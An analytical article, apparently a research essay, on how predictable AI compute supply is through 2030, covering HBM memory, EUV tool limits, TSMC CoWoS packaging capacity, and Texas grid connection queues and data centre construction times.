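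Yield adds more uncertainty. Nvidia wants each HBM4 connection to carry about 11 gigabits per second, and memory makers have trouble reaching that speed without rejecting too many stacks. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues judged that SK Hynix and Samsung were closer to doing so than Micron.

Prices also affect how much HBM is made. HBM used to be much more profitable than ordinary DRAM, which gave memory makers a clear reason to allocate more wafers to it. By early 2026 the shortage had raised margins on ordinary DRAM to about the same level or higher, so AI chip designers may have to pay more for HBM when they negotiate contracts for 2027. A forecaster can estimate the maximum number of DRAM wafers from the available floor space, but has to predict the outcome of these negotiations to know how many will become HBM.

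AI chips could use ordinary DRAM, which yields three or four times as many bits per wafer as high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but it would supply data much more slowly. Memory connects along the edge of the processor, where room is limited. An HBM4 stack moves roughly 2.5 terabytes per second across about 13 millimetres of that edge. Patel estimates that DDR5, the ordinary memory used in servers, would move 64 to 128 gigabytes per second in the same width, 20 to 40 times slower, so much of the processor would sit idle waiting for data. A slower service might suit AI agents that work unattended for hours, but Patel doubts that many customers would choose it because the most valuable tasks are usually urgent.

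### Fabs that missed their dates

Several large American fabs have been under way long enough to compare their opening dates with what the companies first promised.

| Fab | First promised start | Latest or actual start | Main reason for delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 2024 | End of 2024, after a warning of 2025 | Too few workers able to install the tools |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 2026 | Second half of 2027 | Choice of process and American subsidies unsettled |
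| Intel Ohio, first fab | 2025 | 2030 or 2031, as announced in February 2025 | Weak demand and limited money |
| Samsung Taylor, Texas | Second half of 2024 | 2026, as announced in April 2024 | Too few customers |

The longest delays came mainly from weak demand rather than from the difficulty of construction. Intel broke ground in Ohio in 2022, then slowed the work to match demand and save money. Samsung built much of its Texas fab before it had a major customer, and Tesla signed a large contract only in July 2025. Both half-built fabs counted as commitments, but their capacity didn't arrive on time. An order for tools is therefore stronger evidence of future capacity than a building, which a company without customers can leave empty for years.

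Strong demand, by contrast, has led TSMC to speed up construction. In 2024 the company expected its second Arizona fab to open in 2028, and it has since brought the date forward to 2027. Wei said in April and again in July that TSMC was trying to speed up its new fabs wherever it could. During a shortage, a lack of customers is unlikely to delay fabs by several years, and the remaining risks are labour, permits and equipment. A forecaster who applied the average delay from 2022 to 2025 to TSMC's current projects would probably be too pessimistic.

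These four fabs are also a poor sample of AI supply, because they are in a country where advanced fabs are expensive and unfamiliar, and because Intel and Samsung make few leading AI chips. TSMC's fabs in Taiwan matter far more. TSMC had said for several years that it would start making 2 nm chips in 2025, and it began high-volume production in the last quarter of that year and reported good yield. It also kept the same planned start for its new Tainan N3 fab between April and October 2026, though six months is a short test.

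Chips from a fab that opens on time can still be slow to reach wide use. 3 nm (N3) chips first brought in revenue in 2023, but Chiam and colleagues write that the first version had yield problems and cost too much for the improvement it offered. Wider use had to wait for N3E, a simpler version. A forecast based only on the opening date would have put the useful supply of 3 nm chips too early.

### How many chips can the world's EUV tools make?

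Cleanroom space should become less of a problem as the new fabs open. Patel expects it to be the main limit in 2026 and 2027, and EUV tools to be the main limit by 2028 or 2029. He bases his ceiling of about 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year by 2030 on the number of EUV tools.

Patel says a gigawatt of Rubin chips needs about 55,000 wafers on the 3 nm process, 6,000 on the 5 nm process and 170,000 of memory. An EUV tool prints one layer of the pattern across a whole wafer in each pass. A 3 nm wafer needs about 20 passes, so the 3 nm wafers take 1.1 million. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million. Even if each 5 nm wafer also needed 20 passes, the memory wafers would account for about 780,000 passes, or between four and five per wafer.

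Patel assumes that a tool handles 75 wafers an hour and works 90 per cent of the time, so it completes about 591,000 passes a year. Dividing the 2 million passes needed per gigawatt by 591,000 gives 3.4 tools, which he rounds to 3.5.

The last step is to count the tools. The industry had 250 to 300 when Patel spoke in March 2026. He expected ASML to add about 70 in 2026 and 80 in 2027, with annual output rising to about 100 by 2030. That gives a total of around 700. The calculation is then:

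ceiling = tools × wafers per hour × uptime × 8,760 × AI's share ÷ passes per gigawatt

If 700 tools were all used for AI, the ceiling would be 207 gigawatts a year, or 200 with Patel's rounding. Patel counts only the power that servers draw, and a complete site needs 20 to 30 per cent more for cooling and electrical losses.

A tool shortage is plausible even though buyers have plenty of money, because ASML can't expand production quickly. Three and a half tools cost about $1.2 billion and support data centre capacity that costs about $50 billion, so AI companies would gladly pay for more. But the tools are hard to make. Each tool's light source fires a laser at tiny droplets of tin, and the resulting light reflects off precisely shaped mirrors made by the German company Zeiss. The stages that hold the wafer and the mask accelerate at about nine times the force of gravity while staying aligned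 to within about a nanometre. Patel estimates that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss work on these optics, and new workers take a long time to train.

### Varying the inputs

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at Patel's values.

| Change | Ceiling for 2030, in gigawatts a year |
|---|---|
| None | 207 |
| 110 wafers an hour | 304 |
| 220 wafers an hour | 607 |
| 600 tools | 177 |
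| 800 tools | 237 |
| 15 EUV passes per 3 nm wafer | 240 |
| Half of all tool time goes to AI | 103 |

Throughput matters most. ASML rates its NXE:3800E at 220 wafers an hour, almost three times Patel's figure of 75. But ASML measures that rate at a fairly low dose of light, and chipmakers often need a higher dose for fine patterns, which slows the tool. Many installed tools are also older models with lower ratings. The true average is therefore well below 220, but 75 looks cautious for a fleet that will consist mostly of recent machines by 2030. Patel doesn't derive the figure, and he says he left out future improvements for simplicity. He also says ASML is raising the power of its light source from 500 to 1,000 watts, which would let a tool expose wafers faster. Where ASML can fit improvements to installed tools, the ceiling can rise without new tools.

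The number of tools is easier to predict, because most of those that will run in 2030 either exist or are already in ASML's production plan. Patel's 700 is the total at the end of 2030. Tools that arrive that autumn will contribute almost nothing to the year's chips, so about 600 is a better figure for supply during 2030. ASML could also build more than he expects. An analyst on TSMC's July call said ASML had just announced an expansion of EUV capacity for 2028. If ASML made 100 tools in 2028, 125 in 2029 and 150 in 2030, the total would reach about 800, only 14 per cent above Patel's figure, because so many tools would already have been built in earlier years.

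Chipmakers can also reduce the number of passes. N3E already needs far fewer EUV layers than the first version of N3. 3D DRAM, a new form of memory, would store many more bits per pass, and Patel expects it around the end of the decade. If it removed EUV from memory production completely, which nobody plans, the ceiling would rise by about two thirds. Newer logic processes could lower the ceiling by needing more EUV layers.

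Combining these uncertainties gives a wide range for the 2030 ceiling, from 177 gigawatts with 600 tools at 75 wafers an hour to 347 gigawatts, almost twice as much, with 800 tools at 110 an hour. The ceiling therefore fails the 1.5 test even before accounting for AI's share of the capacity. If that share could be anywhere from 50 to 80 per cent, the range for AI chips widens to between 89 and 278 gigawatts, a ratio of about three.

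The calculation is more reliable as an estimate of growth, because an error in the assumed throughput affects both the 2026 and the 2030 figures and largely cancels when they are compared. By Patel's method, the 250 to 300 tools that existed in early 2026 could have supported 75 to 90 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they had made nothing else. Actual additions were 20 to 30 gigawatts. To reach 200 gigawatts, the number of tools has to grow about 2.5-fold and AI's share of their time roughly threefold. Once AI chips use nearly all the capacity, their supply in gigawatts can grow only as fast as the number of tools and their productivity allow. In Patel's forecast, ASML adds about 100 tools in 2030 to a stock of about 600, an increase of 17 per cent, which is much slower than the recent growth in AI compute supply.

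The ceiling in gigawatts also depends on how much power chips use per unit of silicon area. Current AI chips use about one watt per square millimetre. Patel says that designers could raise this to two watts with better cooling, but might get only 20 per cent more operations per second. The same wafers would then support about 400 gigawatts of chips. Because EUV tools limit the area of silicon that the industry can print, operations per second are a better measure of what the ceiling means for AI.

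### Could older fabs get round the limit?

Patel's interviewer suggested making AI chips on older 7 nm lines, which can work without EUV. At 16-bit precision, Nvidia's B100 performs only about three times as many operations per second as the 7 nm A100, and part of that gain came from better design. If the industry has about as many 7 nm wafers as 3 nm ones, a new 7 nm chip might add 50 or 100 gigawatts a year.

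Patel accepts that this could happen if compute becomes valuable enough, but he expects the benefit to be small. Large models run on many chips, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has used 160 GPUs to serve one model. Data moves at tens of terabytes per second or more within a chip, at about one terabyte per second between chips in a rack, and at about a tenth of that between racks. A 7 nm chip holds fewer transistors, so designers must spread the model over more chips and send more data over the slow connections. Comparing operations per second therefore overstates how well the older process performs.

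Patel's main example is weaker than his general argument. He says Blackwell runs some models about 20 times as fast as the previous generation, Hopper, although it performs only two or three times as many operations per second. But he also notes that both use the same process node, so smaller transistors can't explain the gap. Most of it must come from networking, packaging and other parts of the design. Engineers could bring some of those improvements to a 7 nm chip, as Patel agrees, though he says others would not transfer.

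A B200 does about three times as much computation per watt as an A100, so 100 gigawatts of new 7 nm chips no more efficient than the A100 would provide about as much computation as 33 gigawatts of B200s. A modern 7 nm design would do better, perhaps by a lot, so older fabs could noticeably raise the limit on AI compute supply if companies were willing to pay for the extra electricity.

But those fabs already help make newer chips. TSMC says it shares capacity among its 7, 5 and 3 nm nodes, so a forecaster who counts all the 7 nm lines as an extra source of AI chips would count some of them twice. AI chips made on the 7 nm lines would also need HBM. Memory accounts for roughly 40 per cent of the EUV passes in Patel's calculation, so a 7 nm chip with as much memory per gigawatt would save about 60 per cent of the EUV time but need just as many memory wafers.

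## Advanced packaging

A packaging line is much quicker to add than a fab, so packaging plans give forecasters less notice of future supply. Packaging can still limit the whole supply chain until new lines are running, as it did in 2023.

### How CoWoS joins a processor to its memory

Nvidia's H100 package, a typical example, holds one 814-square-millimetre processor die with six stacks around it. In the standard 80-gigabyte version, five are HBM and the sixth is blank silicon for structural support. Each HBM stack has a connection 1,024 bits wide, against 64 for a DDR5 module (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023, *AI Capacity Constraints*). An ordinary circuit board can't hold wires as close together as this requires, so the processor and memory need an interposer to connect them.

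TSMC makes interposers on 300 mm silicon wafers. It attaches the processor dies and memory stacks to the wafer, cuts the wafer up, and mounts each piece on a substrate, a larger board that connects the package to the rest of the server. Forecasters measure CoWoS capacity in these interposer wafers, so 100,000 CoWoS wafers a month can't be compared directly with a fab's output of logic wafers.

Interposers are larger than the reticle limit, the 26 by 33 millimetre area that a lithography tool can print in one exposure. TSMC makes them by stitching several exposures together, but a silicon interposer is only a tenth of a millimetre thick, and larger ones crack more easily. For the biggest packages, TSMC therefore offers CoWoS-L, which uses an organic interposer with small silicon bridges only where dies need dense connections.

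### Why packaging ran short in 2023

Logic wafers were plentiful when demand for AI chips took off. Sales of phones and computers were weak, and TSMC was using less than 70 per cent of the 5 nm capacity that shared a site with H100 production. But most CoWoS packaging capacity already served AI, and Patel and colleagues judged that the boom had used up the remaining slack by the end of March. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told Nikkei, "It is the shortage of our CoWoS capacity."

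Outside packaging firms such as ASE and Amkor offered similar processes but were slow to expand. *TSMC* (Shilov, 2023) reports that analysts thought this was because the work was too risky for these firms. If a package with four processor dies and eight HBM stacks fails, the firm can lose components worth hundreds or thousands of dollars, but it earns only a small margin on each package that works.

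Nvidia ordered logic wafers despite the packaging shortage, and TSMC stored them nearly finished, in what is called a die bank, until its packaging lines had room. A packaging shortage therefore delays some chips rather than preventing their production. When new packaging lines open, output of finished chips can temporarily grow faster than the fabs' output.

### How long a new line takes

The wiring on an interposer is far coarser than the finest layers of a 3 nm chip, so a packaging line needs no EUV tools. TSMC could also reuse some machines from lines that package phone chips, for steps such as plating, grinding and moulding. If a cleanroom is ready, the main delay is waiting for new tools.

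The wait for packaging equipment grew in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* puts lead times at up to eight months, compared with three to six before. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) puts them at no less than seven to nine months. If installation and qualification take another three months, a line that once took six to nine months to add now takes ten months to a year. TSMC has reportedly stopped bargaining for discounts on tools to get them on time. Material shortages can also delay a line that has all its machines. In April, TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) reported that the CoWoS shortage had spread to substrates and packaging materials.

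A new packaging plant takes years to build, but TSMC already had a new building with spare space in 2023. In June of that year it opened a plant at Zhunan in Taiwan that was larger than all its other packaging plants combined. The plant had few tools at first but enough floor space for perhaps a million wafers a year, or about 83,000 a month, across several packaging processes. TSMC also announced another packaging plant that year, costing nearly $2.9 billion, and Shilov mentions a rumour that it would open in 2027. That four-year gap probably overstates the construction time, since companies often announce plants before they start work. The two to three years that TSMC gives for a wafer fab is a safer estimate.

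### What TSMC got right and wrong in 2023

In 2023, TSMC forecast both its CoWoS supply and how that supply would compare with demand. Wei said that capacity would double in 2024. In September, Liu said that TSMC was meeting about 80 per cent of its customers' needs and that the shortage should ease in a year and a half, around March 2025.

TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, as Epoch AI notes, so outsiders can check the first forecast only indirectly. In July 2023, Patel and colleagues expected Nvidia to increase shipments to more than 400,000 H100s a quarter. Epoch AI estimates that by the third quarter of 2024, Nvidia was selling 1.7 to 2.3 times that many H100s and H200s. This is consistent with a doubling of capacity but doesn't prove it, because the 2023 figure was itself a forecast and Nvidia may have taken a larger share of TSMC's lines.

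Liu's forecast about the shortage was wrong. In October 2025, seven months after he expected it to ease, TSMC described packaging capacity as still very tight, according to VectorShift's summary of its earnings call. StatementDog's summary, *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, adds that the company expected to work on closing the CoWoS gap throughout 2026. In July 2026, almost three years after Liu's forecast, Wei told TSMC's investors that packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth".

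The error must have come mainly from demand. If TSMC was meeting 80 per cent of its customers' needs in 2023, expanding capacity by 25 per cent would have met them in full. Doubling capacity would have covered demand 60 per cent higher than in 2023, and TSMC kept expanding after that, but demand must have grown faster still. TSMC could predict its own capacity a year ahead because it was deciding how much to build, but it had no comparable control over demand.

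### Estimates for 2026 to 2028

*Masters of the Supply Chain*, by the analyst firm Creative Strategies, estimates TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the end of 2026. *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, covers a brokerage's forecast for the following two years. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026) repeats capacity figures from the Taiwanese press.

| Source and date | Wafers a month, 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Where the figures come from |
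|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Strategies, 2026 | 140,000 at year-end | | | Analyst firm, which calls it TSMC guidance |
| 聯合新聞網, around mid-2026 | | 180,000 at year-end | 220,000 at year-end | Brokerage |
| Chen, July 2026 | | At least 200,000 | | Market rumour |
| AsiaAI.FYI, September 2026 | 130,000 at year-end | | 260,000 | Taiwanese press |
| Tom's Hardware, autumn 2026 | Over 106,000 | 227,000 | | Industry estimates, through TrendForce |

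TSMC has published none of these numbers. AsiaAI.FYI presents the rise from 130,000 to 260,000 as the company's plan, but the Italian site TecnoAndroid reports the same figures as rumours in the Taiwanese press. The two sites are probably repeating one source.

Different definitions can explain most of the spread for 2026. Creative Strategies puts capacity at 140,000 wafers a month at the end of the year and says that Nvidia has secured about 650,000 wafers, roughly half of the year's output. That implies a total of about 1.3 million wafers, or an average of 108,000 a month, close to the 106,000 in Tom's Hardware. A steady rise from 77,000 a month in January to 140,000 in December would produce that average. The two year-end figures, 130,000 and 140,000, differ by only 8 per cent.

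The disagreement about 2027 is harder to explain. If 227,000 is an average for the year, year-end capacity would have to be higher, which would widen the gap with the brokerage's 180,000. Some analysts may be counting outside firms. The same brokerage expects ASE to have 45,000 wafers a month of its own advanced packaging capacity by the end of 2027, and adding that to TSMC's 180,000 gives 225,000. But Tom's Hardware attributes the whole 227,000 to TSMC, so this explanation is only a guess.

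The highest estimate is 1.26 times the lowest for 2027 and 1.18 times for 2028, both well below the ratio of 1.5. This agreement doesn't show that capacity is predictable two years ahead, because the estimates may not be independent and the brokerage had just raised its 2027 estimate from 170,000.

Even the more optimistic figures imply slower growth than AI compute's recent pace. An increase from 130,000 to 260,000 wafers a month over two years is growth of 41 per cent a year, while the total operations per second in new AI chips have been growing 2.5-fold a year. To keep up that pace, computing power per wafer would have to grow about 1.8-fold a year, unless other firms' packaging made up the difference.

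### Bigger packages and longer tests

A forecaster who knows the number of CoWoS wafers also needs to know the package size to estimate how many chips they will hold. TSMC is now mass-producing packages with interposers of 5.5 times the reticle limit. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* reports plans for 9.5 times in 2027 and 14 times in 2028. A 9.5-reticle package uses 73 per cent more wafer area than a 5.5-reticle one. If TSMC doubled its wafer capacity while every customer moved from 5.5 to 9.5 reticles, the number of packages would rise by only about 16 per cent. If they all moved to 14 reticles instead, the number would fall by about 21 per cent, even with the doubled capacity.

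Not all customers will choose the largest size. A larger package also holds more processor dies and memory, so the change affects forecasts measured in chips much more than those measured in operations per second. Yields could be lower too. TSMC claims that more than 98 per cent of its 5.5-reticle packages work, but it has no production record yet for the larger ones.

Testing is another possible limit that wafer figures leave out. Nvidia's Blackwell reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as Hopper, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long as Hopper. At that upper figure, a Rubin chip would need 1.8 to 2.3 times as much tester time as a Blackwell chip, so a plant that switched from Blackwell to Rubin would need about twice as many testers to maintain its output. Wei said in July 2026 that testers were in short supply and that TSMC was spending more on them.

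### Substitutes for CoWoS

Intel's EMIB-T is the main alternative to TSMC's CoWoS. Instead of a full interposer, it uses small silicon bridges embedded in the organic substrate under the dies. According to TecnoAndroid, it is well suited to the custom chips that companies such as Google and Amazon design for their own data centres. Taiwanese analysts estimate that Intel will have capacity equivalent to 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. That would be about 7 to 11 per cent of TSMC's expected capacity in 2027 and 15 to 20 per cent in 2028.

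These forecasts are for a process that has not yet been proven at such volumes. Intel said in July that EMIB-T was meeting its yield and reliability targets and that it was preparing for customers to increase production in 2027. In October an analyst asked Wei whether TSMC would help customers who had chosen EMIB-T and then couldn't get enough of it, and Wei said it would, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSMC CEO Hints Company Could Back Up Customers*. So if Intel falls short, some of its customers will return to CoWoS lines that are already full.

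Outside packaging firms are also expanding. The brokerage raised its estimate of ASE's capacity at the end of 2027 from 30,000 to 45,000 wafers a month, but it lists ASE's main projects as conventional processors for Nvidia and AMD and network switch chips for Broadcom. Data centres need those parts, though they don't add directly to the supply of AI chips.

GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, has agreed to make silicon interposers for TSMC under a five-year contract worth $2 billion. It expects to increase production in the first half of 2028, about a year and a half after the deal. TSMC will still have to attach the dies and test the packages, so the contract will raise packaging output only if a shortage of interposers is limiting it.

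TSMC is also developing a successor, CoPoS, which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel and so should waste less space on large packages. TSMC has a pilot line, and Wei told investors in April 2026 to expect production "a couple of years later". The brokerage expects the equivalent of 20,000 to 30,000 wafers a month but thinks it is too early to tell whether volume production will begin in 2028 or 2029.

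### How far ahead packaging is visible

Tool orders make packaging capacity predictable about a year ahead. Chen reported that in July 2026 equipment makers were still waiting for TSMC to decide how to divide its orders among them. Tools ordered at the start of August with a lead time of seven to nine months would arrive between March and May 2027 and start producing later. Much of the capacity for the second half of 2027 was therefore not yet on order, and anyone forecasting capacity for the end of that year had to predict TSMC's decisions as well as its deliveries.

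Floor space limits packaging capacity over a longer period, perhaps two or three years, but only loosely, because TSMC can leave a building half empty, as it did at first in Zhunan, or fill it with tools for another kind of packaging. According to TecnoAndroid, the growth to 260,000 wafers a month would come mainly from the AP7 site in Taiwan and from Arizona, where TSMC has no packaging capacity yet and has to fly finished wafers to Taiwan.

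A forecaster can start from TSMC's wafer plans to estimate packaging capacity further ahead. TSMC has good reason to build enough packaging for the AI wafers it expects to make, although it hasn't published a rule for doing so. Packaging, testing, mask-making and some smaller items together take 10 to 20 per cent of its 2026 capital budget, or about $6 billion to $13 billion, while advanced wafer processes take 70 to 80 per cent. Too few packaging lines would limit the use of much more expensive wafer capacity, and far too many would waste money, because packaging lines can't produce AI chips without dies. Wei said in July that TSMC moves money between wafers and packaging according to where the bottleneck is. He also welcomed EMIB-T because it would help TSMC sell more wafers, which bring in most of its revenue.

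The growth figures weakly support this idea. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC sees 70% annual growth in 2nm capacity through 2028* (2026) reports that the company plans to expand capacity at its newest node by 70 per cent a year. An analyst on the July call cited 25 per cent a year for the 3 nm and 5 nm nodes combined between 2022 and 2027. The 41 per cent a year implied for CoWoS lies between the two. But phones and computers also use those nodes, so the comparison can't show how closely TSMC matches packaging to AI wafers.

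Packaging and wafer capacity can also be mismatched for a year or more. In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues thought wafers had replaced packaging as the main limit, yet four months later Wei said packaging was limiting his customers' growth. They may have been describing different customers, or packaging may have become the bottleneck again as packages grew. Either way, a forecaster who assumed packaging would keep pace with wafers would have expected some chips too early. TSMC can store the dies and add packaging lines in about a year if it has the floor space, so this error affects when chips arrive more than how many the industry eventually makes.

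## Power, grid connections and data centre construction

Outsiders can follow data centre construction and power connections more easily than chipmaking, because grid operators publish totals of connection requests and satellites photograph the sites. But developers request far more power than they will use, and many can now get power without waiting for a grid connection.

### From a request to live power

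Patel estimates that more than 70 per cent of AI data centres are in the United States. Texas has an especially long list of proposals, and the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the state's main grid, reports on their progress.

A developer applies for a connection, proves that it controls the land and pays for a study. Engineers then model whether the existing lines can carry the extra load and which new lines, substations and transformers (devices that change the voltage) the site would need. They also check how the site would behave during a fault, because a data centre may disconnect when the grid's voltage dips, and losing a lot of demand at once can destabilise the whole grid. In June 2026 ERCOT warned that four groups of large sites could together drop more than 3.2 gigawatts this way, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the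 Test*.

If the study goes well, the developer signs a contract and pays towards construction, and the utility builds the upgrades. The grid operator then gives permission to switch on the connection. Once the site is connected, its demand rises in stages. Utility Dive (2026) reported in August that 17 large Texas sites had passed every step except permission to switch on, and that they would take about five years to reach their combined peak of 6.6 gigawatts.

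ERCOT used to study connection requests one by one, so each developer had to wait for those ahead in the queue. Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT’s Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026) describes a new process that Texas regulators approved in June 2026. ERCOT will study all qualifying projects of 75 megawatts or more in batches, starting with Batch Zero. It planned to publish the resulting transmission plan in autumn 2027, and developers expect most of the projects to be running by 2030. The consultancy CES gives a similar timescale of four to six years from application to full power for a 500-megawatt Texas campus.

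New power stations take about as long. According to the American Public Power Association's summary of a July 2026 report by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, the median US generator waited well over three years from its connection request to a signed agreement, and more than five years from the request to commercial operation. Gas turbines are also slow to arrive. Google paid deposits in 2026 for turbines due in 2028 and 2029, which implies a wait of two to three years, and Patel's interviewer said Elon Musk had found that lead times for one turbine's blades ran beyond 2030.

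### What the Texas queue predicts

By early August 2026, connection requests to ERCOT totalled about 474 gigawatts, roughly 90 per cent of it for data centres. The Texas grid's record demand is 85.5 gigawatts (ABC13, *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy*). ERCOT (2026) counted about 410 gigawatts of requests in March, so the total grew by 16 per cent in little more than four months.

Very little of this was close to operating. Data Center Frontier gives ERCOT's breakdown for April, when the total was 445.8 gigawatts.

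| Stage in April 2026 | Gigawatts | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321.0 | 72% |
| Under review by ERCOT | 93.7 | 21% |
| Study requirements met | 22.0 | 5% |
| Approved to energise but not yet operating | 3.2 | 0.7% |
| Operating | 5.9 | 1.3% |

The queue is so long partly because a place in it costs little. According to Latitude Media, developers often announce many projects to see which can get permits and power fastest, so a company that needs one site may appear in the queue several times. Texas has tried to discourage this with a minimum study fee of $100,000. It also required most large projects to put up security of $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July 2026 to join Batch Zero, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). For a 500-megawatt site that is $25 million, which is enough to deter a speculator with an option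 on some land. But Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the cost of a large AI data centre at about $30 billion per gigawatt, so the security is less than 0.2 per cent of the cost of the finished site.

ERCOT's experience suggests how heavily to discount requests for power. *2025 RTP Load Update* (Haesler, 2025) covers load that utility executives had vouched for by letter but that had no signed contract. Of the load due in 2024, 55.4 per cent was in service by February 2025. Separately, data centres due between 2022 and 2024 drew only 49.8 per cent of the power they had requested. ERCOT multiplied the two percentages, so a 100-megawatt data centre backed only by such a letter counted as 27.6 megawatts in its plan.

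That discount may be too large for some projects, because February 2025 was only two months after the end of the period and some of the missing load was probably late. It may be too small for others, because the sample predates most of the rush of AI connection requests. ERCOT applied no discount to load with a signed contract.

The record for generators suggests that forecasts should count only part of the capacity covered by signed grid connection agreements. Of the capacity that developers asked to connect between 2000 and 2020, only 13 per cent was operating by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75 per cent. More than 40 per cent withdrew even after signing a connection agreement. These rates don't apply directly to data centres, because a developer with a tenant for a data centre has a stronger reason to go ahead than one without a buyer for a solar farm. But a grid agreement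 is weak evidence of future capacity if the project has no customer or finance.

Forecasts that start from the queue vary widely as a result. For 2030, Texas utilities report a total load of 208 gigawatts, ERCOT's adjusted forecast is 138, and the firm Ascend expects 120, according to Utility Dive. If we take the record peak of 85.5 gigawatts as existing demand, the new load is between 35 and 123 gigawatts. The highest estimate of new load is 3.5 times the lowest, far above the ratio of 1.5 that defines the predictability horizon.

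### The August 2026 pause

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott told ERCOT to check every proposed data centre's ownership, public subsidies, and use of power and water before letting it advance. The same day, ERCOT's *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes* (2026) announced that developers would not receive the decisions due on 7 August on which of them were in the batch. Developers who had posted security ten days earlier got four days' notice.

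ERCOT aims to finish the audit by 10 December. Its general counsel said the Batch Zero study would miss its April 2027 deadline and had no new date yet. The Texas legislature's next session could delay the study further.

KERA News' *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026) reports that the pause doesn't cover data centres under construction that already have approval to connect, sites that generate all their own power, or the parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid. But the 17 sites waiting for permission to energise must go through the audit. If their 6.6 gigawatts arrived evenly over five years, about 1.3 gigawatts would arrive in the first year, or around 1 gigawatt after subtracting cooling and other losses. Patel expected the United States to add roughly 20 gigawatts of AI capacity in 2026, so even a long delay to these sites would reduce that by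 only about 5 per cent.

The pause will mostly affect capacity planned for 2028 and later, which depends on transmission lines that ERCOT hasn't yet chosen. Two months before the pause, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, dismissed local moratoriums because they mostly covered places with few or no data centres. That was reasonable for the moratoriums they examined, but the same argument doesn't apply to Texas, one of the country's largest data centre markets.

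### Ways round the queue

Supply is predictable only if no quicker route adds much capacity, and this is mostly untrue for power. Developers can generate electricity behind the meter (on their own side of the utility's meter), agree to use less at busy times, or take over a site that already has a connection. Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, housed its first Colossus data centre in an idle appliance factory in Memphis, with a gas line nearby.

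Patel expects about half of the capacity that companies add towards the end of the decade to be behind the meter. Only three companies make the large combined-cycle gas turbines preferred for power stations, but SemiAnalysis tracks more than 16 makers of gas-fuelled generating equipment. Their products include converted jet engines, ship engines and fuel cells, which produce electricity from gas without burning it. Patel says each kind could supply tens of gigawatts and that orders for data centres total hundreds of gigawatts. As with any order backlog, some of that capacity is likely never to be delivered.

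Flexible demand could free up a lot of existing grid capacity. Grid operators keep enough generating capacity to meet demand on the hottest days of the year, so much of it is idle the rest of the time. Patel calculates that data centres could use about 200 gigawatts, or 20 per cent of the roughly one-terawatt American grid, if batteries or small gas plants covered the few hours of peak demand. He admits the regulation would be difficult. Spare capacity elsewhere also doesn't help a site whose local line is full. Texas already lets large customers connect if they agree to let ERCOT cut their power when local lines are overloaded.

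### Can money overcome a power shortage?

Grid operators have good reason to think that power will limit data centres. ERCOT's preliminary forecast in April 2026 had peak demand reaching 368 gigawatts in 2032, including more than 250 gigawatts from large new customers. Most of that new demand will never arrive. ERCOT counted 27.6 per cent of the demand from data centres without signed contracts. If the same share of the 250 gigawatts arrived, Texas would still need to serve about 69 gigawatts of new load in six years, equal to 80 per cent of its record peak. Power stations that join the queue now will typically take five years to open.

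Labour is also short. Around 5,000 people worked on the 1.2-gigawatt campus that the developer Crusoe is building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas. At that rate, building 100 gigawatts at once would take more than 400,000 workers, and the United States has about 800,000 electricians. Patel calls labour a "humongous constraint", though he expects builders to need fewer people on site as factories in Asia ship larger finished sections.

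Patel argues that money can overcome the shortage because electricity costs so little compared with chips. A combined-cycle plant costs about $1,500 per kilowatt, and he thinks data centre owners could pay as much as $3,500. If a gigawatt of servers needs 1.3 gigawatts of generators, the extra $2,000 per kilowatt comes to $2.6 billion. Epoch AI puts the total cost of a data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, so the more expensive generators would add about 6 per cent. Patel says doubling the price of electricity raises the cost of running an H100 from $1.40 to $1.50 an hour.

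This is convincing about price and explains why AI companies can outbid almost anyone else for equipment, but it is less convincing about how soon they can get power, because a generator also needs permits and fuel. Oracle's planned campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, part of the Stargate project to build data centres for OpenAI, was meant to run entirely on its own gas plants. Knuhtsen and colleagues followed it through public filings. The developers split the plants into two applications, each just below 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for stricter rules. State officials calculated that the two could emit up to 521 and 388 tons a year. In April 2026 Oracle dropped the turbines and applied to use fuel cells instead, which should emit about 37 tons a year.

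Oracle had money, a customer and a second technology, but the fuel cells still needed a new gas pipeline. The state refused the pipeline a route across public land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review. In June, Oracle was still promising delivery in the first half of 2027, while SemiAnalysis had moved its estimate for first power to 2029.

Money is more likely to overcome a power shortage for the industry as a whole than at a single site, because a company that can't get power in one place can look in another. A shortage is therefore more likely to affect where and when individual sites open than to set a firm ceiling on AI compute for 2030. It can still limit total compute over the next year or two, because the power plants, permits and pipelines needed for that period must already be well advanced.

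### How long builders take

Published building times are hard to compare because they start at different points.

| Project | Time taken | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| First phase of Colossus | 122 days | Fitting out an existing factory with about 100,000 H100s |
| Amazon's fastest data centres | About 8 months | Construction |
| Nebius in New Jersey, first 50 megawatts | 10 to 11 months | Delivery of the first building |
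| Typical data centre | 12 to 18 months | Construction |
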